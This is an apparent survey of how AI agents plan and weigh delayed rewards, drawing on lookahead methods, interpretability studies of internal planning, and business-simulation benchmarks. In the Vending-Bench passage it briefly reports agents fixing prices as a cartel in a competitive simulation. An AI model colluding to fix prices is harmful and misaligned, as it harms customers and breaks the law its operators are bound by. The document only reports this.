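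In many tasks, the instructions also determine how much delay matters. If an agent has to end the year with as much money as possible, a dollar in June is worth no more than a dollar in November, unless the agent can use it in between. A dollar that arrives the following January is worth nothing. Suppose the agent can have $1,000 now or $1,500 in 12 months. With 12 months left, it should wait for the $1,500 if it has no good use for the $1,000. If it can earn 5% a month, it should take the $1,000 and turn it into $1,796. With 11 months left, it should take the $1,000 either way. A perfectly patient agent would therefore choose differently in different situations, and someone who saw only the choices might think its patience had changed. *Why wait?* (2026) similarly criticizes research that treats discounting in isolation, as a property of the agent, because real decisions to wait also depend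 on how rewards and assets grow.

For such an agent, the deadline test is more informative than a discount rate because it shows whether the agent notices that a reward will come too late. But the test gives the deadline and both dates in one short prompt, whereas an agent at work may have read its deadline hundreds of steps earlier and has to keep track of the time left.

An agent's default patience probably matters most when its instructions leave the trade-off open, as when a user asks it to invest some money without saying for how long. Rios-Sialer and colleagues included prompts with no time horizon. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year reward 94% of the time, whichever option came first in the prompt. GPT-5.4 chose it 62.5% of the time when it was $100,000 and every time when it was $300,000 or more, so it responded to the size of the reward, as it should. An agent should wait for $100,000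 rather than take $20,000 after six months if it discounts by less than about 18% a year. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year reward every time when it came second in the prompt but 23% of the time when it came first, so a user can't rely on it to be either patient or impatient.

Even when a model shows a clear default preference on a questionnaire, it may not act on it in a task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared models' answers on 15 established tests of preferences with their behaviour in three games about shared resources. The tests measured concern for other people, equality and the environment, not patience. Preferences inferred from the tests did not consistently predict what the models did in the games, but a description fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others.

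Shortsighted play can have two causes. An agent that takes too many fish from a shared lake may see that the stock will collapse but give little weight to it, or it may consider only the next catch. Abels and colleagues represent the first cause by a discount factor and the second by the probability that the agent looks only one step ahead in a given decision. An agent that discounts the future may choose differently if a user tells it to value the future more, but one that considers only the next catch needs to work out what will happen to the fish.

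## Looking ahead before acting

A fishing agent that considers only its next catch lacks lookahead rather than patience. A two-step example is enough to show the difference. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B, and this also determines what it gets at the next step.

| First action | Score at the first step | Score at the second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 11 |

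An agent that compares only the immediate scores takes A and ends up with 5, while one that works out what follows each choice takes B and gets 11. The second agent is solving the Bellman equation for a very small problem.

An agent can also choose A because it is impatient. With a discount factor of γ, B is worth 1 + 10γ, which is less than A's 5 when γ is below 0.4. A researcher can tell the two causes apart by raising the later reward from 10 to 100. An impatient agent that looks ahead will then switch to B unless its discount factor is below 0.04, while an agent that compares only immediate scores will still choose A.

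Choosing B doesn't prove that an agent looked ahead, either. If it was trained on many similar choices, it may have learned, as a critic would, that B is worth about 11, and it can pick the higher number without simulating anything. Like the lookup table for the $250 offer, it would keep choosing B even if the 10 moved to A.

### Traps on the way to an answer

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that language-model agents which reason step by step usually choose like the first agent. The researchers tested this with questions whose answers lie several links away in a database of facts. To find the river that flows through a novelist's birthplace, for example, an agent starts at the novelist, follows one link to the town and another to the river. The task involves no chance, and the researchers gave the agent a part of the database that was guaranteed to contain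 a route to the answer.

For the diagnosis, the researchers used one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and varied only how the agent chose its links. The single-step method takes the link with the best immediate score. Beam search keeps the eight partial routes with the highest total scores so far. Simple lookahead follows each link for two steps and compares the totals. The researchers developed the fourth method, FLARE, themselves.

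They also identified traps among the first links. A trap has one of the best immediate scores but leads somewhere from which the answer is unreachable or much further away, even though another first link would have led to the answer.

| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Simple lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
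| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search selected more traps than the single-step method because it still ranks routes by their immediate scores. The differences between the methods disappeared when the researchers forced them all to start with a correct link, and all of them failed when forced to start with a trap.

The low recovery rates are partly due to the task, since some wrong links make the answer unreachable. The routes are also short, usually one or two links in one of the three question sets and two to four in another. The experiment therefore shows early mistakes in short tasks and provides little direct evidence about tasks with hundreds of steps.

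### What the propositions prove

Wang and colleagues also prove three propositions, which are easiest to understand by changing the numbers in the two-step example.

1. If the immediate scores favour A, there is an environment with nothing behind A and an arbitrarily large reward behind B. An agent that follows the scores gets nothing, so its shortfall has no limit.
2. A wider search doesn't remove the problem. An agent that keeps eight routes will drop B at the first step if nine other actions have higher scores.
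3. In some environments where every method based on immediate scores gets nothing, looking one step further is enough to get the best possible result.

An appendix turns the same construction against lookahead. Suppose an agent looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps, and no single reward is larger than R. Then there are tasks in which it falls short of the best result by at least

R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

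where the brackets mean rounding down. An agent that looks three steps ahead in a 200-step task can miss 49 rewards of the largest size, because each one lies just beyond the point where it stops looking. With nine steps of lookahead it can still miss 19.

These are worst-case results, so they show that such tasks exist but not that they are common. They also depend on scores that leave out what comes later. If each score were the action's true long-run value, choosing the highest-scoring action at every step would be the best policy, as the Bellman equation implies. Training on delayed rewards is partly meant to improve the scores.

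### Simulate, take one step and replan

FLARE replaces the immediate scores with the results of simulated futures. Before each action, it does the following:

1. It simulates routes from the current state, up to three steps deep, 16 times. A language model proposes up to eight actions at each new state.
2. A language model compares the simulated routes and scores each one as a whole.
3. Each score passes back to every action on its route. An action's value is the average score of the routes that include it.
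4. The agent takes the first action with the highest value, then starts again from the new state.

With only 16 simulations, the method has to choose which futures to explore. At each state it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √( ln N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1) )

where Q is the action's average score so far, N(s) counts the visits to the state, N(s, a) counts how often the simulations tried the action there, and c is 1.4. Suppose that in ten visits, one action has averaged 0.6 over seven tries and another 0.4 over three. The formula gives 1.35 for the first and 1.46 for the second, so the next simulation explores the second. The agent still bases its real action on the average scores.

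Replanning after every step limits the damage from a bad estimate because the agent never commits to the whole route. Averaged over four models and two agent designs, FLARE raised accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8% on one set of questions, where simple lookahead reached 66.5%. On the other two sets, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 89.9% and from 76.5% to 87.8%. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat the much larger GPT-4o reasoning one step at a time in five of six comparisons.

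Beam search and simple lookahead levelled off at lower accuracy as their budgets grew, so more computation doesn't explain the whole gain. Part of the improvement may come from better judging, because FLARE has a model compare whole routes, whereas simple lookahead adds up step scores. The simulations also followed the database's real links. An agent negotiating with a supplier has to predict each reply instead, and its errors can build up with every simulated step.

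### Looking ahead in writing

The conclusion that reasoning isn't planning depends on how Wang and colleagues define a reasoning-based policy. They define it as one that takes the action with the best immediate score, which rules out looking ahead. But a language model that reasons before acting can write that A gives 5 and then nothing while B gives 1 and then 10, add up the totals and choose B. The main experiments also used only Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which their developers had not trained to reason at length.

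One of the paper's own results supports this objection. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, some actions lead to dead ends, so early choices matter. The researchers compared GPT-4o mini agents that used various kinds of search to an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before it acts.

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Reasons and acts in turn (ReAct) | 61.3% |
| ReAct with beam search | 66.7% |
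| ReAct with ordinary tree search | 73.5% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning to think first | 77.4% |
| ReAct with FLARE | 77.8% |

The last two differ by less than one task in 200. An agent can therefore do about as well as one with explicit search without a program that simulates its options. The researchers credit the trained agent with partial lookahead. The result doesn't show how the trained agent did it. It may have considered consequences in its written reasoning, or training may have taught it which first steps tend to work in a household.

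Stronger reasoning models don't always look far ahead. GPT-5.1-Thinking, for example, reasoned almost entirely about its next move in Arghal and colleagues' partly hidden grids. Long written simulations may also be unreliable. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that a network's depth and width cap how many steps it can reason through accurately, and puts the cap at 19 to 31 steps for 12 architectures. An agent with tools can simulate with a program instead, as some do when managing a simulated business.

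### Plans inside a game-playing agent

A network can also look ahead without writing anything down, so researchers have to examine its internal activity to detect planning. Reading a future action from that activity is not enough to show that the network planned it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could probably predict the later outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting requires no planning. A stronger test is to alter the supposed plan and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

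In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied both tests to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. One careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, without a built-in world model or search procedure. However, its network runs three rounds of computation before every move, which gives it some time to plan.

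The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the agent's internal activity than when given the board alone. Their predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets when drawn on the board, though often with flaws.

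These routes changed as the agent computed. In one example, it first planned a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the short one was blocked. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the predicted routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to improve its plan.

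To alter the agent's plan, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added a pattern meaning "never" to the agent's activity for squares on the short route, and a pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route and still solved the level in 90 to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they changed. With random patterns of similar strength, it did so in 28 to 34%. For plans about a box's route, the figures were 56 to 81%, compared with 4 to 32% for random patterns.

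This is good evidence that the agent acts on an internal plan and that such planning can arise from reward alone. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples in which its plan changed from a bad route to a better one.

### Lookahead in chess, and a network that ignores it

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search, so it picks a move in a single pass. The study uses 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. Each puzzle has one best line of play, which includes at least the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

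The chess engine Leela's network keeps separate internal activity for each square, so the researchers could look for a future move on the square where the piece would land. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

They then made a small change to the board that affected Leela but hardly affected the weaker network, and copied Leela's resulting activity for one square into a run on the original board. Copying the activity for the landing square of the player's second move would typically cut a 50% probability of the correct first move to 13%. Leaving aside the first move's landing square and the square they had changed, copying the activity for the most important other square would cut it only to about 37%. Leela's choice of a move therefore depended on information about a later one.

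Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to longer lines. Probes could still read the player's third move, and could read the fourth slightly better than chance, which seems close to the limit. The effect varied greatly with the type of position. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line, disturbing the squares of one line often switched the network's move to the other line. This suggests that the network represents more than one possible line of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

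A network can look ahead correctly and still make the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, nearly half of which end in checkmate, the network would have played the winning move if it had stopped at an earlier layer, but its final output was a different move. The network still showed the signs of lookahead that Jenner and colleagues had described, so the lookahead itself had not failed.

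The winning move was usually a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. Its last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions. When steered against this preference, the network played the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

A forced checkmate involves no risk, so this only resembles risk aversion. The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97% of these puzzles, that estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose. A program that compared the two estimates would nearly always have chosen correctly. The network had the information needed to choose by expected value, but its choice followed a learned pattern instead.

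### Choosing a later word in advance

A language model that writes a rhyming couplet can pick words one at a time and look for a rhyme at the end, or pick the rhyme first and write towards it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls the first improvisation and the second planning, and describes an example of planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a first line that ended with "grab it", the model had representations of "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" representation changed how the line ended.

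Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for this kind of planning. The model's representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word, and must also shape the words before it so that the later word fits. They looked for both in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, by breaking down each model's activity into features that each respond to one concept.

In the simplest test, models continued the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is planning to write "accountant" should first write "an". The smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest was reliable. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and turning them off made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, amplifying these features fivefold made "an" much more likely, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these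 smaller models had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar effect in all 23 models tested. Steering a model towards a different answer also changed the article before that answer. In a harder task, the strongest of these models, Gemma 3 27B, showed signs of adjusting a verb to suit an answer several words later.

Couplets gave weaker results. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme sound in the model's activity at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with their normal rate of about 60% for correct rhymes. The words in between changed too, so the researchers tested whether those changes helped set up the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original and altered lines and had the steered model finish both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each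 case. The models used the rhyme sound to choose the last word but did little to prepare for that word earlier in the line.

These differences between models show why it takes separate tests to establish whether a plan can be decoded from a model's activity and whether the model uses it. For couplets, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) first tests whether a probe can decode the rhyme at a given point in the text, then whether swapping the activity there redirects the model to another rhyme.

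Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training on text puts little pressure on a model to plan. After each prediction, the model receives the correct next word from the text, so it never has to continue from its own bad choice. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from whatever it chose, which may put more pressure on it to plan. Agents undergo much reinforcement learning, so results from small text models may understate how much agents plan internally.

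### Finding a path or weighing the odds

The Sokoban agent's plans can reach the end of a level, but the board has only 64 squares. In chess, the evidence of looking ahead is strong for the player's second move and weak for the fourth. For language models, the evidence covers a single line of verse at most, and often only the next two words. These distances apply only to what a network works out without writing, so they don't limit an agent that can write a plan, store it and return to it after hundreds of steps.

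The experiments also test whether a system finds a path to a goal, which is only part of reasoning by expected utility. Sokoban and the database questions involve no chance. Chess has an opponent, but each puzzle has a single best line, so a network can solve it without assigning a probability to each reply. Writing a couplet requires finding a word that rhymes, which also doesn't involve estimating probabilities.

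A small change to the two-step example would test whether an agent weighs the odds. Suppose the 10 after B arrives only with probability p. An agent that only looks for the best reachable total would choose B whenever the 10 was possible. A patient agent that values every point equally and weighs the odds would choose B only if 1 + 10p is greater than 5, that is, if p is above 0.4. A researcher who found where the network represents p could raise the represented value from 0.3 to 0.5 without changing the prompt, and see whether the choice switches from A to B.

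## Running a simulated business for a year or more

A company that advertises pays today for customers who may stay for months or leave within weeks. This resembles the choice between A and B, except that the company doesn't know the size or probability of the later reward. Since 2025, researchers have let language-model agents run simulated companies for up to 500 days and told them to finish with as much money as possible.

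That instruction settles what the agent should value and how much delay matters. The agent still has to find out how the market works, estimate probabilities and look ahead. It also has to decide how much risk to take, because the instruction doesn't specify whether a likely modest profit is better than a small chance of a huge one.

### A software company with $1 million

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a company that sells software subscriptions. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the company's cash after 500 days. If cash falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends. The agent has 34 tools and can take any number of actions each week. It writes Python programs that set prices, buy advertising, pay for development, negotiate with business customers and search a database of 19 tables.

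The simulation has 26 groups of customers, and the agent must pay for market research to discover some of them. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum quality they will accept, and the minimum quality rises with the price. Customers subscribe if the product is good enough for its price, and cancel if it no longer is when a payment is due. The agent can't see these limits, so it has to infer them from sales, cancellations and posts on a simulated social network. Tastes also drift, the economy goes through cycles, and competitors raise the quality that customers expect.

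Suppose a business spends $60 on advertising to win each customer. The customer pays $25 at once and $25 every 30 days after that, but has a 0.2 probability of cancelling before each later payment. If there is time for three payments, the expected revenue is 25 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) = $61, which just covers the advertising. If there is time for only two, the expected revenue is $45, and the agent should stop advertising. If the probability of cancelling is 0.4, the expected revenue doesn't reach $60 until the seventh payment. An agent can therefore go wrong by misjudging the hidden cancellation rate or by losing track of the time left.

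Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times at its highest reasoning setting. The table gives results for some of these models and for a program that follows fixed rules.

| Model | Final cash in the best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
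| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | Bankrupt by day 59 | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed rules | $15.76 million | – |

Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Only the top three models finished any run with more than the initial $1 million.

Those three made their money in different ways. Fable 5 let its cash fall to about $626,000 by day 30 while paying for advertising, development and computing capacity. It kept a fairly small group of customers into the final week. GPT-5.6 Sol grew fastest but had no customers left by day 420. Opus 4.8 also grew quickly at first but lost its last customer around the middle of the simulation.

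Winding the company down can be rational, since customers are worth nothing to the agent after day 500. But a company that has no customers halfway through earns nothing in the second half. The final balance doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 judged that its customers were no longer worth keeping or failed to keep them.

### How much the scores can show

Reporting each model's best run favours agents that take large risks. An agent that values every dollar equally should care about its average result. If a bankrupt run counts as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $3.77 million. Fable 5 stays in first place, with an average of at least $4.21 million even if its second surviving run ended with nothing. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but its average can't have exceeded $365,000. An owner who wants the higher average should prefer GPT-5.6 Sol to Qwen, but one who needs the company to survive might prefer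 Qwen.

Three runs are also too few to measure the risk of bankruptcy, since one failure in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. All runs used the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but a strategy that suits this market might fail in one where competitors act at different times.

The program with fixed rules had two advantages over the agents. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the same seed and reported the best one. It also used the simulator's table of the best advertising channel for each group, while the agents had to work out the best channels from sales records. The gap between an agent and this program is therefore not a fair measure of the agent's regret.

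Even so, the program is simple. It sets its prices once, serves one customer group, and spends $6,000 a day on improvements for that group and $750 a day on advertising. It never does market research or negotiates. Like the lookup table for the $250 offer, it contains no probabilities or utilities, yet it finished with more money than every agent. A high balance in this simulation is therefore weak evidence that an agent reasons by expected utility.

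Chen and colleagues also estimate that the highest achievable balance is about $2.2 billion, but describe this as a rough calculation rather than a workable plan. They add up what all 26 groups could pay, subtract the costs and multiply by 0.49 to allow for delays and lost sales. The estimate assumes the company starts $9.2 million worth of research projects on day one, when it has only $1 million. The agents may have been able to earn much more than they did, but we can't tell how much more from this estimate.

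Every model Chen and colleagues tested in a 50-day version of the task lost money, and they conclude that models are weak even at short-term goals. This conclusion depends on a profit being possible in 50 days, which it may not have been, since Fable 5 was well below its starting balance on day 30 of its most profitable run. If no strategy can recover its costs in time, the best policy is to spend almost nothing and finish slightly below the starting $1 million. A better measure of failure would be how far each model's final balance fell below that of the best 50-day strategy.

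The harness also had a large effect, so a score reflects both the model and its harness. Chen and colleagues' own harness clears the agent's record every simulated week, keeping only its instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. When they ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two programming harnesses, both agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and made less money. The researchers suspect the cause was these harnesses' built-in instructions, which were written for software work.

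### Expected values in the agents' own code

The programs that agents wrote during their runs are better evidence of how they reasoned. On day 231, Opus 4.8 grouped its customers by join date and plan, then counted how many in each group had cancelled at their latest payment. Of 3,301 early customers on the cheaper plan, 71.3% had cancelled, compared with 2.9% of early customers on the next plan up. It applied these rates to the payments due the following week and forecast revenue of about $142,000, or $90,000 if things went badly. This is a sensible way to estimate probabilities from observations and use them to predict revenue.

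On day 469 of its best run, Fable 5 wrote a program that simulated the remaining weeks under several assumptions about the share of customers who would renew.

| Scenario | Share renewing | Change in cash in the coming week |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | +$23,800 |
| Central | 85% | +$8,500 |
| Bad | 65% | −$52,700 |
| Very bad, with cuts afterwards | 40% | −$129,100 |

In the last scenario, the agent moves to a cheaper version of the product and cuts its running costs if renewals collapse. The program also outputs a figure labelled "EV", apparently for expected value, of $12.534 million in final cash, which is below the central forecast of $12.603 million. So at least one agent has explicitly combined uncertain futures into a single expected value during a long task, and allowed for a later decision in the calculation. This is close to what the Bellman equation requires.

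The company finished with $12.630 million, so the forecast was off by less than 1%. But the company already had $12.587 million in the bank when the agent made the forecast. The expected value implied a loss of about $53,500 over the remaining weeks, whereas the company gained about $42,900. The method was sound, but the agent was too pessimistic about renewals or costs.

The programs are examples from the best runs of strong models, so they don't show what those agents usually do. For a broader comparison, Chen and colleagues asked each agent every week to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also put a larger share of their advertising money into the best channel than random choice would, while the other three put in a smaller share.

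The two stronger agents used the word "if" more often in their notes, which the researchers take as a sign of planning for different futures. This measure is crude, since an agent can write "if" without acting on the condition. The comparison is also between two of the best models and three of the worst, and the two groups probably differ in almost every ability.

Development spending differed in a more informative way. Competitors copy general product improvements faster than improvements targeted at one customer group. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development budget on targeted improvements, Opus 4.8 spent 51%, Qwen 3.7 Max 25% and Grok 4.20 11%. The fixed-rule program spent about 97% on them when it was buying both kinds. An agent that hasn't discovered how competitors respond can look ahead carefully and still invest in the wrong kind of improvement. Much of the difference in results may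 therefore come from knowledge of the market.

### Progress at running a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has the longest record of progress. In it, an agent runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

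Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged a balance of just over $8,000 in a simulated vending machine business, and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The article also describes price-fixing in a competitive version of the simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 later reached $10,937 and Claude Opus 5 $11,182. By late September, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with $15,515, nearly twice Opus 4.6's balance. That leaderboard predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

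Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 a year, according to the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that. The straight line that Andon Labs fits through the record scores rises by $822 a month. At that rate, agents would need almost five more years to reach $63,000. But GPT-6 Astra beat the next best score by $4,333, which is more than five months of progress at the same rate.

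The $63,000 is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, not a human player's score. In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better than the agent running the company's real vending machine. Both can be true, because a real machine may offer less room for profit than the simulated one.

*CEO-BENCH* shows even faster progress within 2026. OpenAI's best run rose from $33,000 with GPT-5.5 to $11.31 million with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's rose from $71,000 with Opus 4.7 to $12.63 million with Fable 5. Part of the increase came from holding on to money already made, since GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point before losing nearly all of it.

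But models rank differently in the two simulations. Chen and colleagues note that Fable 5 ran the software company far better than Opus 4.7 did, yet finished a year of *Vending-Bench 2* with about $5,700, roughly half of Opus 4.7's total. The vending business grows steadily once an agent has found good suppliers, while the software company has to lose money first. Success in one is therefore weak evidence of success in the other, and neither score measures a general ability to pursue distant rewards.

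### Bargaining, fraud and experience

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent gets better at running a business over a year, as it should. The agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online shops, with products and suppliers based on data from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Tmall. Fixed rules determine what each supplier will accept, and a language model only puts the decision into words, so the agent can't talk a supplier into an absurd price. About a quarter of the suppliers are frauds.

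Gathering information takes time in this simulation. Checking the bank balance takes 10 minutes of a 10-hour working day, and writing to suppliers takes 30. An agent that investigates everything has no time left to run its shops, so it has to judge which information is worth the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of ¥1,431,425, the most of the 18 models, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, yet its profits were about average. A rational agent will sometimes accept a loss if checking a supplier takes more time than the occasional loss is worth, so being cheated more often isn't necessarily a sign of poor reasoning. Four models went bankrupt in some of their five runs.

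The agents' clearest weakness was learning. They made 8,647 repeat purchases, each of the same item from the same honest supplier as before. Each supplier bargains by fixed rules, so an agent can infer from past prices how low it will go. But 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of paying less as the year went on. The best learner was Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which comes from the same company as the benchmark.

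Memory limits may explain part of this. The harness deletes the oldest messages when the record reaches 120,000 tokens, and agents can keep only 20 notes, so they can easily lose past prices. The harness warns agents about the deletions, so keeping the right notes is part of the task, but that is a different skill from drawing conclusions about a supplier.

Other benchmarks use different settings. *YC-Bench* (Fan and colleagues) simulates a start-up's first year with clients that follow fixed rules, and *CoffeeBench* (2026) places agents in an economy with other agents of different kinds.

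### Agents against beginners

People as well as AI agents have run the simulated online shop in *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026). An agent runs the shop for 365 days, starting with 3,000 yuan, a third of it as a security deposit. It can list up to 50 products at a time, chosen from 98,843 real ones. When a customer orders something, the agent pays the supplier at once but receives the customer's money later. Refunds, fines and bad reviews come later still.

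Three people with no experience of online selling did the same job. The table compares their average results with those of some of the agents and those of a program that checks the shop daily and fills empty places from a market report. ReAct is a minimal harness, while Hermes adds memory, planning and the ability to run code. The last column gives the share of decision points at which the operator acted during its least active 30 days.

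| Operator | Final assets (yuan) | Orders | Profit margin | Tool calls | Lowest activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217,610 | 9,442 | 35% | 8,311 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 47% | 1,366 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 40% | 4,831 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 51% | 7,257 | 99% |
| Fixed rules | 24,480 | 1,605 | 40% | 3,236 | 100% |

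The best agent finished with 27.3% of what the beginners had. Its three runs varied a lot, so the exact percentage is uncertain. Final balances also magnify small differences, because profits pay for further orders. If both had grown steadily, a weekly growth rate of 5.9% instead of 8.6% would account for the whole gap.

About 12.5% of the people's orders went wrong in some way, similar to the 9 to 16% for the agents in the table. The people's advantage came from selling far more goods at a lower margin. The agents may have charged too much, chosen products with too little demand, or failed to replace products whose sales were falling.

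### Real customers for three days

In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), a test with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money, $2,742 in total.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by losing only $89 per business, though it made no sales. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost $203 per business. A new business has little chance to recover its starting costs in 77 hours, so spending little was a good way to win. The ranking is therefore almost no evidence of which agent would do best over a year.

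### Reasoning, skill and effort

An agent can do badly because it reasons poorly about the future, lacks a skill such as bargaining, or doesn't use the abilities it has. The last problem is common enough to matter. A summary published with *MerchantBench* describes agents that gradually stop acting, check less and less, ignore late feedback, and rely on wrong assumptions they saved to memory. In the simulated software company, Opus 4.8 became passive once it had built up some cash, and Opus 4.7 early on switched to cutting costs and waiting. Andon Labs found that the best vending agents kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, but also that they were good at getting low prices.

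Low activity can't be the only reason the agents did worse than people in *MerchantBench*. With the minimal harness, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as active as the people but ended with less than a fifth of their assets. Qwen3.7-Max earned more than Sol with fewer than a fifth as many tool calls, although more activity might have helped Qwen.

To separate effort from skill, a researcher needs to know what the agent could have achieved with the skills it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a measure that does this. They define goal-directedness as

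GD = ( E[R] − E[R₀] ) / ( E[R*] − E[R₀] )

where E[R] is the agent's average return on a task, E[R₀] is the average return from acting at random, and E[R*] is the best average return possible with the agent's level of ability. A score of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. An agent with modest abilities can score 1 without solving the task perfectly.

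The researchers estimated E[R*] by testing each ability separately. In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest possible tower. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the same model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulated a builder that made errors as large as the model's in that test and always picked the two blocks with the highest estimates.

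Suppose the blocks are 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm high. The best tower is 17 cm, and a random pair averages 15 cm. If the simulated builder averages 16.8 cm and the model averages 16.2 cm, the model's goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. The model falls 0.8 cm short of the best tower. Limited measuring skill accounts for 0.2 cm of that, and failure to use the skill accounts for the other 0.6 cm.

The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the length of the record didn't explain the decline. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead after measuring each one once.

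Models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across four tasks, and in a similar order when measured by how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Goal-directedness therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait of a model, at least in block-building tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

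A rational agent may still get a low score. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to finish quickly and write briefly. A model that gives weight to those aims will stop measuring sooner. In terms of bounded optimality, the extra measurements may take more effort than a slightly taller tower justifies. Interpreting the score this way also requires assuming that the agent understands how the steps fit together, since a planning failure would otherwise look like a lack of effort.

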